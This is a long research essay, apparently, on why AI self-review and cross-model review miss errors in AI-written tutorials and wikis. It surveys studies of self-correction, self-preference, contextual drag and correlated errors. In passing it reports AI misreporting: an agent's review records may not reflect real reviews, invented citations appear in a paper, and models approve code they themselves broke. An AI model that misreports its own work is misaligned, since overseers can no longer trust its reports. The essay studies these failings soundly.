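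A lint would find nothing wrong here. The pages agree, the links work, and a script that redid the arithmetic would confirm every number. But the pages all use the wrong divisor, and with the correct one the figures are 10, 3.16 and 1.41. The lint shows that the pages use the same formula, which is useful to know, but it doesn't show whether that formula is right.

A knowledge base can be well structured without any evidence for its claims. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) presents an online encyclopedia of about a million articles that models wrote from memory. Every article has a permanent address and a panel showing which other article led the model to it. A reader can follow this chain back from article to article without finding any evidence for the claims in the first one.

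Repetition doesn't show that a claim is true either. In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026), an LLM compared a year of AI-written autobiography with independent records of the person's life and found specific false claims that recurred across many days. Repeating a claim unchanged creates no contradiction to find, so exposing these errors took outside records. The paper acknowledges that its audit also relied on AI to check AI, because a model assigned the 366 verdicts and the author gave explicit written confirmation of only four.

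Each claim can also be compared with its source, which comes from outside the wiki. If the variance page cites a textbook chapter that divides by n − 1, this comparison can reveal the error even when every page in the wiki divides by n. A model making the comparison can misread the chapter, but it doesn't have to remember the right divisor. Software can also search the original document for a quoted passage. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) found no adequate match for 6% to 8% of the passages that a model had supplied as evidence, though the rate was about 1% once it left out tables and figures.

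The result depends on what counts as a source. If the student put the AI-written tutorial in the sources folder, the page on variance will match it exactly. The rule against changing sources then preserves the mistake. A real textbook can also be wrong, but the student's assistant is unlikely to have introduced its errors.

Studies of these wikis often check answers against the wiki but not against the sources it was built from. Wright (2026), in *Potential for Enhanced Learning in Machine Learning Classes*, tested a wiki made from a university course and reports that 98% of its answers were "grounded", meaning that a model judged every claim in the answer to follow from the wiki pages the answering model had been given. If a page misreported a lecture, an answer that repeated the error would still count as grounded.

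Cochran acknowledges the same limit. Two people checked 100 claims against the passages cited for them. They both found support for 78% of the claims from RAG. For the claims from the wiki, one found support for 78% and the other for 86%. But RAG cited the original papers, whereas the wiki cited its own pages, and Cochran didn't measure whether those pages reported the papers accurately.

The automated scorer in the same study also shows that consistency is weak evidence of accuracy. When Cochran ran it again on the same claims, it changed only 10% to 14% of its verdicts, yet it agreed with the two human judges on only about half the claims. A programming error had cut every cited passage to its first 1,500 characters, which shortened nearly all of the passages from RAG and none from the wiki. The first version of the paper reported a large advantage for the wiki on this measure, but Cochran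 withdrew that finding after the comparison with human judgements exposed the error.

### What the pages leave out

Even a perfect check of each claim against its source would not detect facts missing from the pages, and neither would a check for contradictions or bad citations. In one of Anthropic's tests, several agents wrote to a shared page at the same time, and only 41 of 57 facts remained. Anthropic addressed this by changing the instructions to give each contract its own page.

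A single writer loses facts too. In *WiCER*, Huerta (2026) had Claude Sonnet turn sets of 80 documents into wikis on 17 topics. The documents were fictional, so a model answering questions about them could not already know the facts. Claude was asked to keep about 75% of the length but kept 35% on average. When a small model answered questions from these wikis, 53% of its answers received the lowest possible score, compared with 17% when it read the original documents. A larger model that could go back to the sources would lose less, but the facts would still be missing from the wiki pages.

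Huerta found the gaps by testing the wiki with one question from each source document. When an answer failed completely, the system went back to that document, extracted the facts needed to answer the question and told Claude to keep them when it rewrote the wiki. One or two rounds recovered about 80% of the lost quality. Telling Claude to preserve facts without first identifying the ones it had dropped helped much less. The questions came with the documents, so Claude did not choose what the wiki was tested on.

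## Why a model misses errors in its own work

The wiki lint, Ge's /review-tutorial command and a plain request to "check this lesson" are usually self-review. Self-review can miss an error for at least four reasons. The model may not know the right answer. The earlier conversation may bias its verdict. The model may favour text that resembles its own. It may also fail to correct an error in its own reply that it would correct in someone else's. The remedies differ. For example, opening a new session doesn't help a model that doesn't know the right answer.

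### Asking a model to try again

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to correct their reasoning without outside feedback. The models struggled, and sometimes their answers got worse. A second attempt can lower a model's score by changing correct answers to wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. If it then fixes 5 of its 20 mistakes but spoils 8 correct answers, it ends up with 77. A survey of the early research, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), concluded that self-correction works on tasks where reliable outside feedback is available.

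Later results are more encouraging. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on about 100 questions from each of seven question sets. Self-Refine, in which the model criticises its answer and then rewrites it, raised the average score across several models from 75% to 82% on competition mathematics and from 86% to 92% on school arithmetic. Another method, Reflexion, lowered the arithmetic score by 19 points when the models had no outside tools and raised it by 3 points when they did. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, already do some checking as they go and gained little from these methods.

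The largest gain was on a set of very hard science questions, where Self-Refine raised the score from 19% to 41%. These questions normally come with four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A starting score below that suggests the second attempt also fixed something besides the science, perhaps the format of the answers.

All these tests score the final answer, but someone who asks a model to review its own tutorial wants to know how many of its real mistakes the model will report.

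### Models that approve code they have broken

*Articulate but Wrong* (Reddy, Lolla and Sanku, 2026) measured this on a task where a script can check the answers. Models had to update code from Python 2 to Python 3 without changing what it does. In Python 2, dividing 5 by 2 gives 2, because dividing one whole number by another rounds down. In Python 3, the same expression gives 2.5. If a model copies the division unchanged, the new code runs without an error but returns different numbers.

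Eleven models each converted 60 short Python 2 functions using three differently worded prompts, 1,980 conversions in all. A third of the functions contained a trap like the division one, a third needed only straightforward changes, and a third needed no real change. A script then checked whether each conversion returned what the original code would have returned. On the functions with traps, 262 of 660 conversions (39.7%) changed the behaviour, compared with 7% on functions that needed no change.

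Next, in a separate call, each model received the old code and its own new code and had to judge whether the two behaved the same. The prompt didn't identify the author of the new code. The models caught 179 of the 262 faulty conversions, about 68%, and approved the other 83.

Few of the models were close to that average. Six of them approved none of their own faulty conversions, two approved 21% and 26%, two approved 77% and 82%, and one approved all of its own. The three with the highest rates account for 70 of the 83 misses. Models that made more errors didn't necessarily miss more of them, since the model with the most faulty conversions caught them all. But Reddy and colleagues don't report how often the models rejected good conversions, and a model that rejected everything would also have caught all its errors.

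The model that approved everything often described the relevant language change correctly. In one review it explained that the division operator discards the fraction in Python 2 and keeps it in Python 3. It then concluded, "Since the candidate code uses the same division operator, the behavior remains the same", although its explanation implies that the behavior changes. One possible reason is that the review began with its verdict, so the explanation may have been written to fit it. Reddy and colleagues didn't test whether asking for the reasoning first would help.

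Self-review still did well here for its price. It found two-thirds of the errors, and Reddy and colleagues estimate that rerunning the whole experiment, conversions and reviews included, would cost about $3.40, or less than a tenth of a cent per call. Current models should do better, since the eleven tested included several old and small ones. But without a test like this, users could not have known whether they had one of the six models they could rely on for this kind of error or the worst one, whose approval was uninformative.

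### The model doesn't know the right answer

If in training an assistant has learned the false rule that dividing by n gives an unbiased estimate of the variance, it will write that in the lesson and find nothing wrong with it in the review. It can be careful in both roles and still miss the error, because it applies the same rule both times.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for errors of this kind by asking models the same science and trivia questions repeatedly. They counted a wrong first answer as a self-consistent error if 15 further answers all meant the same thing. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

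Tan and colleagues then tried several ways of detecting the errors. In one, they asked the model whether its own answer was true, which is close to self-review. They scored each method by the chance that it rates a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so a coin toss would score 50%. For one Qwen model on the science questions, asking the model scored 67% on errors that varied and 53% on self-consistent ones. In another method, they used disagreement among a model's answers as a warning. For a Llama model on the same questions, that method's score fell from 88% on errors that varied to 46% on self-consistent ones, as one would expect when every answer agrees.

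Reasoning at length reduces the number of errors but makes the remaining ones more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen models whose reasoning can be switched on or off, so that nothing else about the model changes. Each answered every problem eight times. Althoubi then calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If n answers are wrong, and nₐ of them give the particular answer a, this is

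C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

where the sum runs over the different wrong answers. Suppose five answers are wrong, three of them giving 12 and two giving 15. Then C = (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 40%. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, reasoning raised the average from 38% to 51% for the smaller model and from 30% to 49% for the larger. It rose in all ten comparisons, which covered five sets of problems.

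Over the same ten comparisons, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%. Someone who uses a reasoning model will therefore see fewer mistakes, but asking again is less likely to expose the ones that remain. Li (2026), as summarised in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), similarly found that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger models do, because the stronger models' errors are deeper.

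A model that applies its ideas consistently may not be a more trustworthy reviewer. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models produce something with a given property and then judge whether it had that property. In one test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, then answered the new question. Models often failed to pick the option they had just made correct. However, the models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of the medical errors that physicians had confirmed. This is only an association across ten models in one field, but it fits the idea that a model can be consistent by using the same wrong concept when it writes and when it reviews.

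Another model may not share the mistake. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. The overlap can be larger, though. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared some confident wrong answers in an exploratory sample of 46 questions.

### The conversation pulls the verdict

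When a model reviews its work in the same session, its input still includes the text that led to the mistake. For the variance lesson, that might include the outline, the reasoning behind the formula and an earlier assurance that the formula is standard. Even if the model can produce the right divisor, this text may make it more likely to repeat the wrong one.

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how a wrong solution affects a new attempt. They gave models a problem with a wrong draft, told them to check the draft, and asked for a fresh solution. On 13 hard competition problems, a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, scored 52% without the draft and 19% with it. GPT-5 fell from 88% to 82%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 94% to 90%. On some other sets, these two stronger models scored no lower with the draft.

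Telling the open models that the draft was wrong didn't restore their scores on most tasks. In a number puzzle where the researchers could compare the structure of solutions, the new attempts were closer to the wrong draft than attempts made without it. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell as it repeatedly revised its own answers, but rose when it answered several times independently and the most common answer was chosen.

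The drafts came from a few open models, so GPT-5's losses can't be explained by it having written them. This matters for fresh-session review because a new session removes the outline and the earlier assurances, but the reviewer still has to see the lesson, including the wrong formula. The student could avoid this by asking a new session which divisor gives an unbiased estimate before showing it the lesson.

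In a long review session, a model's earlier verdicts can also affect its later ones. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had 12 models give yes-or-no judgements on code, forum comments and meals. Each item appeared either alone or after a run of judgements that were 90% yes or 90% no. The run moved later verdicts by about five percentage points on average, generally towards the more common answer in the run. The effect was about twice as large on items where the model's verdict already varied, and five earlier judgements had as much effect as fifty.

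Five points is small compared with the differences between Reddy and colleagues' models. But a lint may check hundreds of wiki pages in one session, and the effect is largest on the doubtful pages, which most need a careful reading. Temkit recommends a new session for each item.

### Models favour text like their own

An LLM estimates how likely each possible continuation of a text is, so it can also measure how likely a finished passage is. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) argues that models acting as judges tend to treat likely text as good text. A model assigns high likelihood to its own writing and to that of closely related models, so it gives both higher marks. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies that found that judges favor their own model family, including one that controlled for differences in quality.

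*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, a 2024 study of news summaries by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, found that the better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. But a news summary has no single correct version, and a good model may be right to prefer its own.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore used mathematics, factual questions and code, where answers can be checked. It looked at cases where a model compared its own answer with another model's and exactly one was right. On mathematics, when the largest Qwen model tested preferred its own answer, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time.

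Both figures can be true because the model was seldom wrong. Suppose its answer is the right one in 95 of 100 pairs, and it chooses its own answer in all 95. If it also chooses its own answer in four of the other five pairs, it is still correct in 95 of the 99 cases where it prefers itself. A reader who looked only at the overall record would conclude that the model judges itself fairly, even though it missed four of the five errors that a review is supposed to find.

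The 86% may overstate the bias, because a model that got a question wrong may be unable to tell which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took questions where the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior and replaced it with another model's wrong or inferior answer. The judge still often chose the worse answer, even though neither answer was its own. On average, this accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, leaving 10.4% that might be real bias.

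When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the 2024 experiment on news summaries, they found no self-preference left. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were more likely to choose another model's inferior summary than an inferior one of their own. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so this part of the study has no human standard. Some bias remained elsewhere, mostly in larger models. On factual multiple-choice questions, the largest Qwen and Llama models favoured their own wrong answers more often than another model's, by 19 and 23 percentage points respectively.

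The two studies had different results on whether having the judge write out its reasoning before the verdict helps. Chen and colleagues found that it substantially reduced the harmful kind of self-preference. With the added control, Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects, and self-preference increased in some Qwen models.

In these experiments, a judge chooses between two answers, whereas a student who wants a lesson checked submits only one. A preference for familiar text can still make a false sentence in that lesson look right to the model. But if Roytburg and colleagues are correct, most of the apparent favouritism comes from the model's lack of knowledge, because a model that can't solve a problem is a poor judge of the solution, whoever wrote it.

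### The self-correction blind spot

The fourth explanation applies to errors that the model can correct. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1 and gives the answer as 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model continues a reply of its own that already starts with the answer 3. In Tsui's example, the model corrects the user's error at once but leaves the one in its own reply.

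Since the model corrects the error in one position, it must have the necessary knowledge. Tsui defines the blind spot as the share of this ability that disappears when the error moves:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of those in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80 = 65%. The average blind spot across 14 open models that don't reason at length was 64.5%. Tsui tested two of Anthropic's models and found blind spots of 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

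Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. People who write example answers for a model usually supply polished ones, so the examples seldom include a mistake followed by its correction. In the ordinary training sets Tsui examined, the typical example contained no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two sets of text written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other.

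Two remedies support this account. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without further training. Training one small Llama model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models, which learn from many such examples, had a small blind spot or a negative one, meaning they did better with errors in their own replies.

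As Tsui points out, the 64.5% does not estimate how often models overlook their own mistakes in ordinary use, because the errors were planted. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, or something else may have stopped them from using it. Moving a real mistake into the user's message therefore seems to help much less than moving a planted one.

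Other researchers have reported better self-correction than Tsui found. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) also inserted errors into models' own reasoning. They report that a range of open models often corrected the errors, including models without special training for long reasoning. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models reviewing their own wrong code rate it more leniently in the conversation that produced it than in a new one. Telling a model that it wrote the code doesn't by itself cause this leniency.

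### What a new session can remove

A new session should remove most of the conversation's influence, because the reviewer no longer sees the plan or the earlier assurances. It should also remove the blind spot, since the work now arrives in the user's message. Song gives this as a reason to expect fresh-session review to work better, but didn't measure the blind spot directly. The other two causes remain, because the new session runs the same model, with the same gaps in its knowledge and the same sense of which sentences look normal.

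In Reddy and colleagues' experiment, the models already reviewed the code in a separate call, with no sign of who had written it, so neither the earlier conversation nor the blind spot can explain the 83 faulty conversions they approved. Missing knowledge may explain many of them, but it doesn't fully explain the review that described the change in division correctly and then drew the wrong conclusion. That model failed to apply a fact it had, and a new session wouldn't necessarily fix that either.

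Whether a new session catches the error depends on how n got into the lesson. If the assistant knows that the divisor should be n − 1 but copied n from the student's notes, a new session that hasn't seen the notes has a good chance of catching the error, especially if the student asks about the divisor before showing it the lesson. If the assistant learned the wrong rule in training, it will probably approve the lesson in every session, and the student can't distinguish that from approval of a correct lesson.

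## What a fresh session or a different model adds

The student could get a second review of the variance lesson in a few minutes, either from the same assistant in a new session or from another developer's model. A new session starts without the earlier conversation, and a different model may not have learned the same wrong rule. Song tested both remedies in two linked studies, using material that included technical tutorials.

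### Thirty pieces and ten kinds of review

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 30 pieces in Korean: ten short programs, ten tutorials and ten scripts for talks. In separate sessions, it then planted 150 errors, giving each piece a false fact, a contradiction, something that would fail in real use, something a reader could misunderstand, and an omission. For example, a program for counting working days included Saturdays. A tutorial on logging in to websites used one secret key for two kinds of token that should have had separate keys. A talk about MCP, a standard for connecting models to other software, credited it to OpenAI instead of Anthropic.

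In the earlier study, Claude reviewed each piece in the session that produced it, then made a second pass. It also reviewed each piece in new sessions, some of which included the user's original request. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) gave the same pieces to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper and lighter model. Song ran each arrangement three times on every piece, for a total of 900 reviews. A program then matched the reported problems with the planted errors.

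| Reviewer | What it saw | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, same session | Conversation and piece | 27.1% |
| Claude, second pass in the same session | Conversation, piece and first review | 21.7% |
| Claude, new session | Request and piece | 23.8% |
| Claude, new session | Piece only | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Request and piece | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Piece only | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Request and piece | 26.8% |
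| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Piece only | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Request and piece | 24.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Piece only | 27.0% |

Leaving out the request raised the score for every reviewer except GPT-5.4. Song suggests that a reviewer who sees the request checks whether the piece does what the user asked, while one who doesn't has to judge the piece on its merits. The score differences are small, though, and none is firmly established.

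### A second look by the same model

A fresh session did about as well as the original one, and the difference between 28.6% and 27.1% was not statistically significant. Both found about the same number of planted errors, but the fresh session reported fewer problems per piece (4.5 against 5.6), so its precision was higher.

The first version of the earlier paper reported a clear advantage for fresh sessions. It tested only the first of the three runs, in which the fresh session scored 37.2% and the original session 25.7%. In the second run, the original session scored higher, at 28.6% to the fresh session's 25.0%.

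Song threw out the third same-session run because its error descriptions might not have come from real reviews. Claude Code had carried out the reviews and copied the results into files without keeping the raw output, and 92% of this run's error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. The run also had the lowest score of the three, 19.4%, and including it would have made the fresh session's lead significant in the revised paper. The conclusion therefore depends on whether to trust records that an AI made of its own work. Song treats the other same-model records as unverified too, since they also lack raw output.

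A second pass in the same session scored 21.7%, worse than a fresh session, and the difference was significant. Part of the difference may come from the prompt, which asked Claude to concentrate on places it had not mentioned before. If Claude did so, it would have left out errors it had already reported, which would lower the score because the 21.7% counts only what the second pass reported. But even when Song combined the two same-session passes from the first run, they found 53 of the 150 errors, while one fresh session found 56 in its best run. Since that comparison uses the fresh session's best run, the safer conclusion is that the second pass added little.

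The experiment may understate the value of a new session. Because Claude planted the errors separately, the original conversation contained no reasoning supporting them. The student's conversation probably would contain such reasoning, and Song's design does not measure the benefit of removing it.

### A different model

GPT-5.4 scored highest overall, but its lead over a fresh session of Claude was not significant either. Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude reviewing its own work in the original session.

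The pattern was much clearer on the ten tutorials. All six cross-model arrangements scored between 30.1% and 42.1%, while all four same-model arrangements scored between 17.4% and 24.5%. Even the lightweight model beat Claude. On code, however, a fresh session of Claude scored 40.7%, ahead of GPT-5.4's best score of 37.2%. Song guesses that Claude's own programming knowledge helps it review its code, while a different model has different expectations of a document and so finds different faults. Ten tutorials is a small sample, and Song didn't test these differences for significance. Still, the gap on tutorials is wide, and the student's lesson is more like a tutorial than a program.

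The reviewers were best at finding false facts. GPT-5.4 found 58% of them when it had the request, compared with 48% for a fresh session of Claude. It also found more of the contradictions, 53% compared with 37%. Both missed most of the omissions, with GPT-5.4 finding 21% and Claude 19%.

Song's data don't show whether GPT-5.4 did well because it doesn't share Claude's mistakes or because it is simply a good reviewer. Other evidence suggests that the reviewer's skill matters a great deal. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 revised each other's programs, so both reviewers differed equally from the author. Claude fixed 26 of GPT-5.5's failing programs and broke 5 that had worked. GPT-5.5 fixed only 3 of Claude's and broke 13, leaving fewer working programs than before.

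A different model family has a more consistent advantage when a model only has to decide whether an answer is right. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models solve problems from nine sets and judge solutions. They measured the gain from judging by how much more often accepted answers were right than answers overall. The gain was smallest when models judged their own answers, and usually largest when a model from another family judged them. Among models trained to follow instructions, better problem solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) likewise found that, on all seven question sets tested, choosing the answer several models agreed on worked better than letting the model that wrote the answers choose among them.

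### Combining two reviews

Two reviews can come from the same model or from two different models. In the first run, a fresh session of Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors, and GPT-5.4, which saw only the piece, found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two fresh sessions of Claude found 42.7%. Using two different models therefore found 14 percentage points more, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 22.

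These are the best figures for each pairing. The mixed pair still looks better over all combinations of runs. A Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review together found between 44.7% and 56.7%, while two Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%.

But two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 pieces where all the calls succeeded, they found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that was not significant. The student could get most of the benefit by asking the stronger reviewer twice. When Song included findings from a third model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the total rose only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

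Repeated reviews by one model overlap more than reviews by different models. Two fresh Claude sessions both found 52% of the errors that at least one of them found. The overlap was 46% for Claude and GPT-5.4, and 37% for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The lower overlap with Flash doesn't necessarily mean that it adds more, because a reviewer that finds few errors can't have many in common with another reviewer.

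Song also tried the reviewers on news. Claude analysed 12 articles that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had examined, and the reviewers looked for 43 errors. Over three runs, GPT-5.4 found 77% of them and Claude 56%, and together they found 86%. Part of the increase comes from counting six reviews instead of three. A further check used published results from ReaLMistake, a collection of real mistakes in models' answers, and found that pairing different models raised the share of wrong answers detected by only half a percentage point, well within chance. The models in that collection date from early 2024, so this neither confirms nor refutes the result with planted errors.

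### Doubts about the scores

The matching program determines what counts as a find, and nobody checked its results by hand. It gives a report points for naming the right line, sharing keywords with the description of the error, and classifying the error correctly, but naming the right line is enough by itself to count as a find. A reviewer that complains about the wording of a line containing a false number can therefore get credit for finding the false number.

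The program may also score reviewers unequally. The error descriptions are in Korean, but 20 of the 30 fresh-session reviews in the first run were in English. Those reviews would share fewer keywords with the descriptions, so Claude's fresh sessions may have found more errors than their scores indicate.

Claude also planted these errors itself, and it may miss more of the mistakes it makes unintentionally. If so, these scores overstate how well same-model review works, and a different model would have a larger advantage on real lessons than Song measured. Results on naturally occurring errors would settle this, but ReaLMistake so far gives the idea little support.

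Song's own paper is a small example with errors that weren't planted. A fresh session reviewed the draft and found 15 errors, including figures in the summary that didn't match the results. A later session concentrated on the references and found invented or wrong author names in 7 of the 15 entries, all of which the earlier review had missed. The first published version still credited Tsui with figures that do not appear in Tsui's paper. Song corrected this after comparing every citation with its source.

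### Models that make the same mistakes

How much a different model adds depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices would have matched 33% of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

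Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because wrong options are rarely equally tempting. Suppose a question about the divisor for the sample variance offers n, n − 1, n + 1 and 2n. Two people who had never met and didn't know the answer would probably both choose n. Some of the agreement between models must also come from one wrong option being more tempting than the others. Free-form answers leave more room to differ, which may be one reason Tan and colleagues found much less overlap between two models.

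Which models agree most depends on more than how tempting the wrong answers are. After controlling for other features, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only two to seven percentage points more often than models from different companies. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

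When one model judges another, it accepts a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly related models. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge gives no credit for a right answer that it mistakes for a wrong one.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for the fact that good models agree simply by being right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. Only agreement beyond this suggests that they resemble each other, so the measure is

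similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models agreed in this sense on 91% of questions, their similarity would be (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for a model's confidence in each option. They compared 130 models, pairing only those from different developers, and found that similarity rose with accuracy. They also had nine models judge other models' answers. All nine gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, and differences in accuracy didn't fully explain the preference.

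Panels of models show what such similarity costs. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. With k judges and an average correlation φ between their errors, the number of independent judges that would carry as much information is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

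When all nine panel members agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, unanimous mistakes would have been very rare. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for its best member. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people, and people often disagree about such sentences, so not every error is clear-cut. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel's nine votes carried only as much information as about 2.7 independent votes.

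*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but a user who doesn't know the answers can't tell which model to believe.

Choosing models from different developers reduces the correlation only slightly. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same developer and 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different developers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the closest. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested newer models and found correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them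 on a mixed set of questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder set. Chen also gave 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, a set of competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the share predicted from the correlations between pairs. Averages over pairs therefore make a large panel look safer than it is, although the 5.2% rests on only 17 problems.

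These results are compatible with Lu and colleagues' finding, which favours reviewers from other model families. Self-review is the weakest kind of model review, so almost any other capable model improves on it. Among those other models, the reviewer's skill probably matters more than who developed it.

### Counting the errors that both reviewers miss

Let m₁ and m₂ be the shares of errors that two reviewers miss, and ρ the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

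P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

If the two reviewers miss errors independently, ρ is 0 and the share that both miss is m₁m₂. The other term is the covariance of the misses, which equals ρ times their two standard deviations. A yes-or-no event with probability m has a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)). When ρ is positive, the reviewers tend to miss the same errors. At worst, the weaker reviewer misses every error the better one misses, so it adds nothing.

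In Song's first run, Claude missed 94 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses were independent, we would expect both to miss 150 × (94/150) × (86/150) ≈ 54. In fact they both missed 65. Putting these numbers into the formula gives

ρ = (0.433 − 0.359) / (0.484 × 0.495) ≈ 0.31

The 11 extra errors could arise even if the two models share no mistaken beliefs, because some errors are hard for every reviewer to find. Suppose half the errors in a lesson are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer misses 20% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones. Each reviewer then misses 50% overall. Even if the models have nothing in common, both will miss 4% of the easy errors and 64% of the hard ones, which averages 34%, rather than the 25% you get by multiplying their overall rates. This probably explains part of Song's gap, since both reviewers found about half of the false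 facts and only a fifth of the omissions.

Researchers have tried to separate difficulty from similarity. Kohli found that difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about an item, explained 7% of the panel's shortfall, or 14% with a finer measure. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more alike on harder questions. But tasks that are easy for people can be hard for all current models, so these measures may miss some of the relevant difficulty.

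An error that both reviewers miss stays in the lesson whatever the reason, but the reason affects what to try next. A model with different training might catch a false belief that both reviewers share, but an error that is hard for every model to spot requires a much better reviewer or evidence from outside the models.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used the same formula to study how often two models accept the same false claim. They trained small classifiers to read a true-or-false verdict from each model's internal activity. For one kind of classifier, choosing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For another kind, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share for individual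 pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. The number of errors two reviewers share depends on how many errors each makes as well as on correlation, so a different developer's model is a poor choice if it is noticeably less accurate.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both statements, they must share an error. The student could ask two models separately whether dividing by n gives an unbiased estimate and whether it gives a biased one. But the method can't detect a shared error if both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because two correct models would also accept one statement and reject the other.

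### A thousand claims

Suppose an AI-written course contains 1,000 claims, of which 50 are wrong. Each reviewer approves 40% of the wrong claims and 95% of the true ones, and the student keeps only claims that every reviewer approves. For simplicity, the reviewers' mistaken rejections of true claims are independent.

| Reviews | Wrong claims approved | True claims approved | Share of approved claims that are wrong |
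|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 950 | 5.0% |
| One | 20 | 903 | 2.2% |
| Two, with independent misses | 8 | 857 | 0.9% |
| Two, with ρ = 0.31 as in Song's data | 12 | 857 | 1.3% |
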